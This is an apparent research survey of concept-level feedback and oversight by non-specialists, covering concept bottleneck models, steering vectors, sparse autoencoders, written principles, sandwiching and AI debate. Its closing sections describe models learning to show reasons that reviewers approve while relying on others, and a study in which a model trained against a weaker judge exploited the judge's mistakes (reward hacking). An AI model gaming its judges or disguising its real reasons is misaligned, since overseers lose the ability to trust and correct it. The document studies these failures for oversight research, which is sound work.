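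Removing concepts has had three different effects in tests on six bed and table scenarios from MetaShift. It helped in 2022 and made no difference in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. In the 2026 test, it lowered the linear model's average accuracy from 85.0 to 78.1 per cent and the non-linear model's from 84.8 to 83.1 per cent, possibly because the models had only about ten concepts per class.

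Removing concepts that seem obviously irrelevant can also reduce accuracy. In a linear model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Bénard and colleagues found 13 concepts that made no sense as evidence for their class, such as "horse's foot" and "feline" for frogs. Removing them cut accuracy from 96.4 to 85.1 per cent. The removals were reasonable given the concepts' names, but the scores evidently carried useful information that the names didn't describe. The non-linear model had only five such concepts, and removing them lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

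Removing concepts could still harm the non-linear model, however. When the researchers removed its background concepts on Waterbirds, its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on water fell from 89.3 to 36.1 per cent, because it now called most birds landbirds. Retraining it with only the concepts that described birds raised this accuracy to 82.7 per cent. Accuracy on waterbirds on land, its weakest group, ended at 41.3 per cent, compared with 34.9 before any editing. This modest gain is a reason to change the training data as well, as Enouen and Galhotra did with CBDebug.

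### When the explanation leaves out the problem

A user also has to find the spurious concept before she can remove it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people do this. They asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a misleading signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures. Ninety-nine participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, and 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners.

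Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
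| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance of concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations without a warning made people less enthusiastic about the flawed classifiers, but didn't lead any group to clearly reject them. The only group that clearly rejected them had both a warning and a display of concepts. That group's median for the sound classifiers was only 3, one point above its median for the flawed ones. The medians combine people with and without machine-learning experience, so they don't show how well lay people did.

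*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), an earlier study involving some of the same researchers, found that its 54 participants judged whether a model was defective mainly by its predictions, even when they had heat maps. People who judge this way can easily miss a spurious correlation, because a model that relies on one often still predicts correctly.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations by computer, using models that estimated the age of children's bones from x-rays of the hand. The flawed models were trained on data in which the x-rays of one age group carried a hospital's tag. The concept method revealed the reliance on the tag when "hospital tag" was on the list of concepts to test. When the list contained only parts of the hand and wrist, the results for the flawed and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. The method failed to detect a reliance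 on blurred backgrounds even when the researchers tested for blur specifically.

Conversely, heat maps often highlighted the tag in models that did not rely on it, so a user could waste effort removing it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. Its evidence is a computed score for how well explanations distinguish flawed models from sound ones. A computer can pick up differences that a person looking at a few explanations would miss, so this evidence does not contradict the results with people.

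These studies explained ordinary networks, not concept bottleneck models. In a strict bottleneck, a hospital tag can affect the label only through the listed concepts. For example, the tag could raise the score for a particular bone, and its effect on the label would then look like the effect of that bone.

### What a non-expert could notice

Evidence on this point is indirect, because Adebayo's participants judged finished models and the tests of leakage and side paths did not involve users.

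People with no training in machine learning could probably spot the crudest naming errors. Anyone can see that a redstart's throat is black, not white. One of Bénard's linear models for satellite images used "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for a sea or lake, and anyone can see that this is odd. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), crowd workers judged how well descriptions of a network's units matched the units. They agreed with the description 76.4 per cent of the time for a concept model and 65.2 per cent of the time for an ordinary network, so they did not approve everything.

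A wrong concept name is harder to notice when it still fits the pictures people are shown. In the *Discover-then-Name* study, participants judged whether a concept's name fitted the 12 pictures that activated it most strongly. They could notice that a "yellow" concept responds to something else, but not that a "beak" concept responds to whole birds, because nearly all the pictures would contain a beak.

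A user is unlikely to notice leakage without help. A grass score of 0.3 looks like a reasonable "probably not", and she would have to compare many pictures to discover that the score also indicates land. She might notice that an accurate correction made the label worse, but could easily blame herself. A side path is just as hard to recognise, because the label stays the same when she changes a concept, which also happens when the concept has a small weight. A switch to turn off the side path would let her tell which is the cause.

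Collapse after a removal should be the easiest failure to notice if the system shows how its predictions have changed, as EluciDebug did for email. A user who sees every bed get a new label can undo the edit without knowing why it failed. But a display of changed predictions would not reveal a hospital tag that was never on the list. To find the tag, she would need x-rays on which it points to the wrong answer, and she would have little reason to look for them unless she already suspected the tag.

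## Concept feedback to language models

An email sorter's choice of folder is either right or wrong, but a chatbot that suggests restaurants can give thousands of acceptable answers, and often only the person who asked can say which are good. Researchers therefore rely on ratings from people or other language models to score a correction, since they can't use F1 or worst-group accuracy.

The list of concepts is also open-ended. The bird model had 112 attributes that people had labelled, but a chatbot's user may want answers that are cheaper, less flattering or easier for a child to follow, and the model may have no internal feature that matches what the user means. The effects of a correction are also harder to trace. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the earlier tokens as input for the next, so a change in the first sentence can alter everything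 after it.

A user can give a language model concept-level feedback by adjusting a concept inside it, stating a principle, or explaining which differences between two answers matter to her.

### A slider for a concept

While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is a second list that a program adds to the first so that the model expresses some concept more strongly:

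**h**′ = **h** + ε**v**

Here **h** is the layer's list of numbers for one token, **v** is the steering vector and ε is the strength. A negative strength pushes the text in the opposite direction. To find the vector for "luxury", researchers run the model on texts that express luxury and texts that express thrift, then look for the direction that best separates the two sets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a similar method with pictures of stripes.

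Suppose **h** has only two numbers, (1, 0), and the model scores two possible next words by multiplying these numbers by fixed weights and adding the results. With weights of (1, 2) for "expensive" and (2, −1) for "cheap", the scores are 1 and 2, so "expensive" has a 27 per cent chance of being chosen. If **v** is (0, 1), adding it at a strength of 0.5 changes **h** to (1, 0.5) and the scores to 2 and 1.5, which raises the chance to 62 per cent. A strength of 1 raises it to 88 per cent. In a real model the vector usually acts on every token, so it affects the whole answer, and too high a strength makes the text incoherent.

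In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) had 14 people from the United States and Canada try controls of this kind. Half of the participants used language models every day, and some may have had technical training. Participants looked for gifts, a holiday, a restaurant and recipes, using a different version of a chatbot for each task. One version accepted only typed requests. Another added a slider, for example from budget (−100) to luxury (100). A calibrated version based its setting on people's choices between pairs of sample answers, made before the conversation. An adaptive version changed its setting when a user expressed dissatisfaction, for example by complaining that the gifts were too expensive.

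Before the tasks, participants rated their own preferences from 1 to 10. A program then measured, for example, whether each reply was closer in wording to online reviews of expensive businesses or of cheap ones. The table shows how strongly these measurements correlated with the chatbot's setting and with the user's stated preference.

| Version | Setting and reply | Preference and reply |
|---|---|---|
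| Typed requests only | not applicable | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibrated | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Replies matched people's preferences better with steering than with typed requests alone, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 14 people, a correlation of 0.46 would not be statistically significant. The reported significance levels make sense only if each reply counts as an independent observation, but replies in the same conversation are not independent. Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that the version without steering was a weak comparison because it didn't help people phrase their requests.

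The calibrated version's replies matched people's preferences best, but its settings had almost no relation to what it wrote. For one participant who wanted luxury, the calibration settled at −75, well towards budget, and the participant kept asking for designer options to compensate. At least some of the good match therefore came from what participants typed. This was possible because the researchers had picked a model that still responded to typed words while a vector was steering it. In four of the five models they tested, typed preferences about cost made no significant difference to the steered replies.

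Participants were not significantly more satisfied with any of the steered versions than with the plain one, and did not feel significantly more in control, but they did expect the steered versions to remember their preferences better. Every participant preferred a steered version, but they split between the slider (six), the adaptive version (five) and the calibrated one (three). One participant objected that the chatbot and the user may understand the slider's concept differently. Popowski and colleagues had found that people predict an algorithm's behaviour poorly when it applies a concept differently from them, so users may misjudge what a slider does from its label.

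### Choosing a feature from thousands

A slider works only for concepts that a designer has chosen. A sparse autoencoder offers a much longer list. It is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time:

**z** = f(**Ex** + **e**)

**x̂** = **Dz** + **d**

Here **x** is the layer's list of numbers, **z** holds the feature values and **x̂** is the network's reconstruction of **x** from them. The function f sets low values to zero, and the network learns the numbers in **E**, **e**, **D** and **d**. It is trained to reconstruct **x** accurately, with a penalty for using many features at once.

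Each feature has its own direction, which is a column of **D**. Call this column **u**. If a user changes the feature's value from *z* to *α*, and the program keeps whatever the reconstruction missed, the layer's numbers become

**x**′ = **x** + (*α* − *z*)**u**

Changing a feature is the same as adding a steering vector. The training data has no concept names, so another language model usually names the features afterwards by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly.

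In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a tool for finding a feature by searching for a concept. They used a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features for each of its 26 layers. That makes about 426,000 features, too many for a person to check one by one.

In a demonstration, an expert searched for "plant" and found a feature whose description mentioned plants. One of the texts that strongly activated the feature was about a factory, so it responded to the word "plant" as well as to the botanical meaning. The expert changed the feature's value while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. With a high value, the model wrote more about plants, and with a low one, it wrote about feelings and the environment. Someone who had read only the description might have lowered the value to get rid of gardening tips and unintentionally affected texts about factories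 too.

Twelve computer science students tested the tool. All had taken part in research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. They looked for the feature closest to "negative emotions", then explored a topic of their choice. Their average ratings of the tool ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5, but ratings don't measure whether they found the right features or changed the model's text as they intended. Li and colleagues caution that novices might have more difficulty. Another study of feature descriptions, *Semantic Regexes* (2025), also recruited experts. In it, 24 people who worked with AI interpreted 12 features of GPT-2, an early language model.

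### Whether the internal controls work

The best-known automated test of these controls is AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and others published in 2025. It gives a model ordinary instructions, such as writing a poem, while a steering method tries to bring in a concept such as baseball. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for its fluency, for how well it follows the instruction and for how well it includes the concept. The overall score is

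3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but any zero rating makes the score 0, so a method gets no credit for mentioning baseball in incoherent text. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders did poorly.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that wrong feature names caused much of the poor result. They renamed features using internet forum posts that their writers had tagged with topics such as "baseball". They named a feature after a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. With the new names, sparse autoencoders did nearly as well as LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, but still worse than prompting. Misnamed concepts had also undermined edits to image classifiers.

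The improvement may have other causes, because Jørgensen and Hansen also set a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used the same strength for all. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum. Their results show that some features do what their names suggest, but a user starts with a concept she cares about, which may not be among the 50.

A model can also seem impossible to steer towards a concept because of a technical choice that users never see. Researchers usually compute a steering vector from the model's internal values at one of the formatting markers that follow the user's text. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested four such markers with 512 concepts, including moods, fears and areas of expertise. Vectors computed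 at one marker steered the model towards 10 per cent of the fears, compared with 75 per cent at another. Choosing the marker automatically for each layer raised the success rate for all concepts from 49.3 to 78.2 per cent, and further changes raised it to about 95 per cent. A user given a badly made vector might conclude that the model lacks the concept.

The results also depend on how specific the request is. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested concepts at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest level might be showing enthusiasm, the next expressing it in a celebratory way, and the most specific using the word "hooray". A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 4, and the researchers combined them using the same kind of average as AxBench. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B, averaged over concepts from personality,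 sentiment and language style.

| Method | Broad concept | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Vector from average differences | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector that a program trained for steering | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Vectors worked as well as prompts for broad concepts, but the simpler vector had almost no effect on exact wording. A slider might therefore suit a request for more warmth, but someone who wants a particular phrase should ask for it.

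These comparisons may overstate how well prompting works for lay users, who can find it difficult to write a good prompt even when one would give the best control available. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, which followed AxBench's procedure, a language model wrote the prompts. People who typed their own requests in the restaurant and gift study got replies with little relation to their preferences.

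Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead built control in from the start by training a language model with a separate input for concepts, which the text cannot change. The model has 844 controls, made by grouping features from a sparse autoencoder. In automated tests, it responded more strongly to these controls than a similar open model did to prompts or steering vectors, and it resisted prompts written to undo the steering.

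A user can describe the behaviour she wants in one sentence, and a program turns the sentence into settings for the 844 controls. When the program only matched her sentence to the controls' descriptions, the settings were almost unrelated to ones calculated from examples of the behaviour, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction. A learned correction raised the similarity to 0.41.

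Resistance to prompts helps when someone is trying to misuse the model. But the participant whose calibration had gone wrong partly steered the model back to luxury gifts by asking for them, which might not have worked with a model that resists contrary prompts. Users of such a model would need access to the controls as well as the text box.

### Principles in the user's own words

A user who tells a chatbot to ask about her budget first has stated a principle, but it usually lasts only for that conversation. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that adds such principles to the instructions a chatbot receives before every reply. The 14 testers were designers, software engineers, data scientists and researchers at a large technology company. All had written prompts before, so they were not lay users.

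Each participant spent 20 minutes improving one chatbot with the full tool and 20 minutes improving another with a simpler version. One chatbot planned holidays and the other suggested meals. The full tool showed three possible replies at a time. Participants could praise, criticise or rewrite a reply, and a language model turned their reaction into a principle. In the simpler version, they saw one reply at a time and wrote the principles themselves.

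When a user mentioned Japan, the holiday chatbot replied with a complete seven-day plan, and one participant complained that it had ignored the user's interests. The tool turned this complaint into an instruction to ask about interests before proposing a plan, which applies to every later conversation about a destination.

With the full tool, participants wrote an average of 6.8 principles, compared with 4.4 with the simpler one. They also rated their principles' ability to guide the chatbot higher, at 5.8 out of 7 compared with 4.0, and found the work less demanding. The researchers did not test whether the finished chatbots followed the principles or whether other users liked their replies better. They had also encouraged participants to write at least ten principles, so a higher number doesn't mean that people had more to correct.

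The tool suggested three reasons why a reply was good or bad, and 45 of the 95 principles came from suggestions that participants picked. One participant disliked an answer about pizzerias but did not know why until he read the suggestions. They may have helped him express an objection he already had, or anchored his judgement and given him a new one.

People can express things in written principles that they can't express by moving a slider or deleting a word. In a preliminary study, eight professionals wrote 79 principles for chatbots of their choice. Some applied all the time, such as a limit of 20 words per reply, and others only in certain situations, such as asking where the user is before recommending a restaurant. One principle, for a role-playing game, was that players should not succeed at the first attempt, which the chatbot could follow only over several turns.

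This flexibility also makes mistakes easier. With the simpler version, people often wrote principles that were too vague, such as telling the meal chatbot to be aware of dietary preferences. The full tool sometimes made the principles too specific. With both versions, people sometimes wrote conflicting principles. The non-programmers who wrote instructions for social media filters had similar trouble getting them right.

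### Foreseeing what an instruction will do

Even a clear instruction can have effects its author did not intend. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people in the United States, recruited online, to write instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. Before talking to the chatbot, participants predicted how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The researchers compared these predictions with scores based on how far the model's activations (its internal numbers) at the end of the instructions pointed in each trait's direction.

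On average, the predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness. Higher predictions still went with higher scores for every trait, so people had some idea of what their instructions would do.

The estimate of how wrong people were depends on whether the scores are accurate. Nobody rated the chatbots' replies for these traits, so the study did not measure how honest or sycophantic the chatbots actually were. To check the scores, the researchers had a language model write instructions that called for each trait at five strengths. The intended strength explained between 73 and 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for empathy and four other traits, but only 34 per cent for making things up. Participants made their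 predictions on a scale from 0 for one trait to 10 for its opposite, with 5 as the midpoint. Comparing these predictions with the scores therefore requires treating an 8 as 60 per cent of the highest score the researchers could produce, and participants may not have used the scale that way.

Forty-two randomly chosen participants saw a chart of the scores before they used their chatbots. They found it helpful, rating it 6.0 out of 7, but it didn't lead them to revise their instructions more often, create chatbots with different traits, or feel more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. They trusted their chatbots slightly more than the other group did (5.6 against 5.1 out of 7, p = 0.042), but this was the only significant difference among ten comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a little worrying, because the chart raised people's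 trust without improving their chatbots.

One participant did use the chart as the researchers had hoped. They had asked for truth and honesty, noticed that both had little weight in the chart, and then received false information from the chatbot. The participant could see a problem in the chart, but a user who has already asked for honesty may not know what else to write.

### Principles that training applies

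A principle in a prompt affects a model only while it is in the prompt, but developers can also train the model to follow it. In one method, Constitutional AI, a language model rewrites answers that break a written principle, and further training on the rewritten answers changes the model's parameters. The evidence on how well this kind of training carries over to new situations comes from developers, not lay users.

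In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments with older versions of the company's model, Claude. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas. Training on documents that explained how and why Claude should act in certain ways also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, it did better on that test but not in separate audits.

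This resembles the difference between concept-level feedback and instance labelling. Examples of correct behaviour in particular cases taught the model little beyond those cases, while material about reasons and principles had a wider effect. But the developers could write large amounts of training material and run audits to see what had changed, while a user who adds one sentence to her chatbot's instructions can't do either.

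Training on particular cases has a narrow effect, so a user who tries out a principle in a few conversations could easily conclude that it works when it would fail in others.

### Saying why one answer is better

Many language models learn from comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to write more like the chosen ones. These choices are as ambiguous as labels. If a reader prefers a long answer with sources to a short one without them, the model may learn to write longer answers when she only wanted the sources. She could remove the ambiguity by saying that the sources matter and the length doesn't.

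*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of feedback with a simulated car rather than a language model's answers. When a driver turns the wheel, the program compares the car's planned route with the corrected one, and uses what the driver says at the same time to tell which differences matter. It scores a route by a weighted sum of up to six features, such as distance from cones, distance from puddles and speed, and has to learn the weights that reflect the driver's preferences.

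Suppose the driver steers away from a cone and towards a puddle, ending up 1 unit further from the cone and 1 unit closer to the puddle. A program that learns only from steering adjusts each weight in proportion to the change in distance. If it raises the weight for avoiding cones by 1, it also lowers the weight for avoiding puddles by 1, even though the driver may dislike puddles as much as before.

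Now suppose she also says "Stay away from the cones!" One language model picks out the features she is talking about. Another estimates how much each weight should change and how certain that estimate is. The program then combines her words with her steering:

change in weight = *v* × (*s* × *d* + *m*) / (*v* + *s*)

Here *d* is the difference between the two routes on that feature and *m* is the change her words suggest. The value of *s* is high if her meaning is uncertain, and *v* is high if she seems to be talking about that feature. For the cone, *v* might be 1, *s* 0.25, *d* 1 and *m* 2, so the weight rises by 1 × (0.25 + 2) / 1.25 = 1.8. She didn't mention the puddle, so *v* might be 0.01, *s* 100, *d* −1 and *m* 0, and its weight falls by only 0.01.

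Fifteen people whom the paper calls non-experts, presumably in robotics, used a steering wheel and a microphone to try three methods in varying order. One method learned from their steering alone, another learned from their words and used the steering only to interpret them, and QuickLAP learned from both. Before each test, participants saw how the car should drive. They then corrected its driving and watched what it had learned.

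QuickLAP's weights were closer to the correct ones than those learned from steering alone (p = 0.040) or from words alone (p = 0.015). Participants ranked it above both other methods and rated it as more understandable and collaborative than steering alone. They did not find it significantly easier to use or more predictable.

The study had much that the chatbot studies lacked. It recruited non-experts, let their feedback change the system, and compared the result with a known target and two other methods. Bo and colleagues also measured whether replies matched people's preferences, but they compared their system with a version that had no other way to learn from feedback.

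Simulations would have overstated how well words alone work. That method did about as well as QuickLAP with simulated drivers and in a pilot study with 12 experts who corrected a robot arm. The simulated drivers used phrases like "avoid the obstacle", which closely matched the program's features. The non-experts often said things like "move to the right lane", which does not match any single feature. One told the car to stay away from an obstacle while steering towards it, and another pronounced "cone" as "coin". When the program had both kinds of feedback, it could use one to interpret the other.

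Someone comparing two written answers can't demonstrate what she wants by driving, but she can edit a sentence and explain why. Her edit would show what she meant by a remark such as "too pushy", and the remark would show which of the changes mattered. A program would still have to find the features she had in mind, and text has far more possible features than the six used for driving. The drivers also knew how the car should behave because they had just seen it. A reader comparing two answers about an unfamiliar illness can explain why she prefers the tone of one, but she can't tell which is more accurate without help, such as a debate between two models.

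## What the evidence implies for oversight by non-specialists

Lay people have improved some classifiers by telling them which words or concepts to ignore. The crowd workers who deleted surnames from the religion classifier could tell a Christian message from an atheist one themselves. Non-specialists overseeing much more capable AI systems might not be able to judge the answers, and would then have to rely entirely on judging the reasons for them. The classifier results therefore don't show that non-specialists could oversee such systems in the same way.

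For that to work, four assumptions have to hold:

1. The overseer knows which concepts should count.
2. The model's concepts have accurate names.
3. The important faults are among the concepts the overseer sees.
4. Edits to the concepts do what they appear to do.

### How well the assumptions hold

Non-specialists usually know which concepts should count when the fault is crude. The crowd workers, for example, largely agreed about the surnames. Agreement was much lower when relevance depended on specialist knowledge, as when students had to decide whether "olive crown" was a good reason to call something a landbird. Harder tasks probably involve more concepts that take specialist knowledge to judge.

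The evidence that concept names are accurate is weaker. In some bird models, the leading concept was often one that the bird didn't have. A user can see that a bird's throat isn't white, but nobody can tell from a language model's answer whether a feature named "honesty" responds to honesty or just to confident wording.

A fault may also be missing from the display, as the hospital tag on the bone x-rays was. Enouen and Galhotra argue that bottleneck models that discover their own concepts make shortcuts explicit, so that users can find and remove them. This helps only if the shortcut appears as a concept that people recognise, and a more capable system has more concepts to search.

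Edits to image classifiers have had mixed results. Developers can check an edit without relying on the overseer's judgement by running the edited model on new cases with known answers. They can't do this when nobody knows the answers, which is when oversight most needs to improve.

All four assumptions are therefore most plausible for a simple classifier with a crude fault. Among the concept studies, the one with the accurate blackjack adviser came closest to the harder case, because the adviser chose better moves than its users, whose changes to its concept scores generally made its advice worse.

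### Sandwiching

Other researchers have studied the harder case directly. In a sandwiching experiment, which Cotra proposed in 2021, the model is more capable at a task than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without the experts' help, and the experts check those results only at the end. For example, people without medical training might try to get a chatbot to give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then evaluate. The non-experts face the same problem that everyone would face with a system more capable than any human, except that here the experts can find their mistakes.

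Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with a language model but not inspect or retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions on many subjects, and the other answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. Each group had five hired workers, but the researchers excluded one person from each group's results because they scored so well unaided (84 and 89 per cent) that they hardly counted as non-experts.

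| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People helped by the model did better than either people or the model alone, but not as well as experts. They also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 per cent with the model's help, but they were right only 75 per cent of the time. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which strategies worked. Someone overseeing a system that outperforms every expert would not get that feedback.

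The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that people could spot the model's errors. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she gets about 55 right. A model gets 60 per cent right, both on the questions she knows and on the others. If she answers the 40 herself and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, she gets 40 + 36 = 76 right, though she has overruled the model only where she already knew the answer. These figures are invented but close to the real ones for the exam questions.

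In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. The strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online scored 55 per cent unaided and 71 per cent after chatting with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it helped when the AI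 was wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They averaged 74 per cent, or 73 per cent when GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer also averaged 73 per cent, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers.

The research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any one of the AI's claims increased people's trust in its conclusion. The same could happen with concepts. A user who confirms that a bird has the beak the model reported may become too sure of the species.

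### Debate with non-expert judges

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that each debater will expose the other's false claims. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time, and responds to the judge's questions. An early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used people as debaters and advisers. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. Dishonest advisers deceived them 40 per cent of the time.

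Later studies used language models as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The 21 human judges were non-experts only because they could not read the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 after debates in which the debaters could cite sources. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical.

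*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them began with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

The table shows how often people chose the right answer. The "before" figures for the 2024 study come from judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

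| Study | One adviser, before | One adviser, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

People did better after debate in all three studies, but the 2026 result is weaker than a 16-point gain suggests. The judges in that study started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the gain could have come from people changing their answers at random. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges, which is too few to show that 57.6 per cent is better than guessing. A vote weighted by people's confidence worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Group discussion after the debate brought no further improvement.

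The 2024 scores may have been high partly because judges had some evidence they could trust without knowing the subject. A program checked debaters' quotations from the story against the text and marked those that matched as verified. The 2026 debaters had no hidden text to quote. The tasks, models and judges also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

The single adviser is also an easy baseline to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that debate may do better partly because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time. A real assistant normally argues for the answer it favours and is usually right, so it can be hard to do better than agreeing with it. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped people do better than they did with a modern frontier model that chose which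 answer to defend.

Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but success rates fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

### What concept feedback could add

Unlike a debate, which settles one question, a correction to a concept can apply to many. Carro and colleagues tested whether the effect of a debate carried over by asking some people a related question afterwards. These people answered correctly 58.4 per cent of the time, not significantly better than chance. If judges could also mark a reason as irrelevant, a program could apply that decision to later cases, as EluciDebug did with words, although it would apply mistaken decisions too.

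Concepts inside the model could also serve as evidence. The participants in these experiments saw only what the models wrote. A debater might point out that a feature named "hospital tag" was active when its opponent processed an x-ray, and a program could confirm the activation, as it confirmed quotations from the stories. The judge would still have to trust the feature's name, which a program can't confirm so easily.

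Nobody has tested either idea in the experiments described here.

### Why judging a reason can be easier

The best argument for concept-level oversight is that people can often tell whether a reason is relevant even when they can't tell whether an answer is right. Someone who can't predict which borrowers will repay a loan can still say that the typeface of the application form shouldn't affect the decision. Whether the applicant's postcode should count is partly a question of fairness, and experts in predicting repayment have no special authority on that. Khan and colleagues say the use of weaker judges rests on a similar assumption, that identifying or criticising a correct answer is easier than producing one.

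Zhou and colleagues also tried to make each judgement easier. Their program helps a user specify a website by splitting the job into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user selects or ranks options, or replies "don't care" or "don't know". The program updates the remaining questions after each set of answers and finally writes a requirements document. This is closer to concept feedback than debate is, because the user says which properties matter and doesn't have to judge a finished product.

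The researchers scored each document by the share of the user's intended requirements it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share rose from 35.9 per cent after an ordinary conversation to 55.4 per cent, the 54 per cent relative improvement that the paper emphasises. But a Gemini coding tool that asked no questions scored 46.4 per cent, and the improvement over that was only 19 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 59.7 per cent for the better alternative to 61.8 per cent.

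In most of these tests, a language model played the user. Users also decide for themselves what website they want, so the results support using small questions to elicit preferences, but they don't show that such questions help people judge facts they don't know.

Ruling out bad reasons also doesn't show how much the remaining ones should count. A loan model may still give too much weight to income after it stops using the typeface, and recognising this takes knowledge of lending.

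### Reasons that only sound right

The strongest argument against relying on people to judge a model's reasons is that a plausible reason may not be the one the model used. This is already a problem when a concept has the wrong name or carries hidden information. It could get worse if developers train a model to give reasons that people approve of.

Suppose developers reward a bone-age model when reviewers approve of the concepts it displays. Reviewers object to "hospital tag", so the model gets less reward when that concept has a high score. It can get more reward by ignoring the tag or by letting the tag raise its score for "bone density", a concept reviewers accept. Reviewers would see the same list of concepts in both cases. In the knee x-ray models, joint training had already let concept scores drift from what their names describe, even without reviewer feedback.

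Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of problem with mathematics questions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to write solutions that a weaker Gemini model, acting as judge, would accept as correct. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results. During training, the judge accepted more solutions while the share of correct ones fell. The model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

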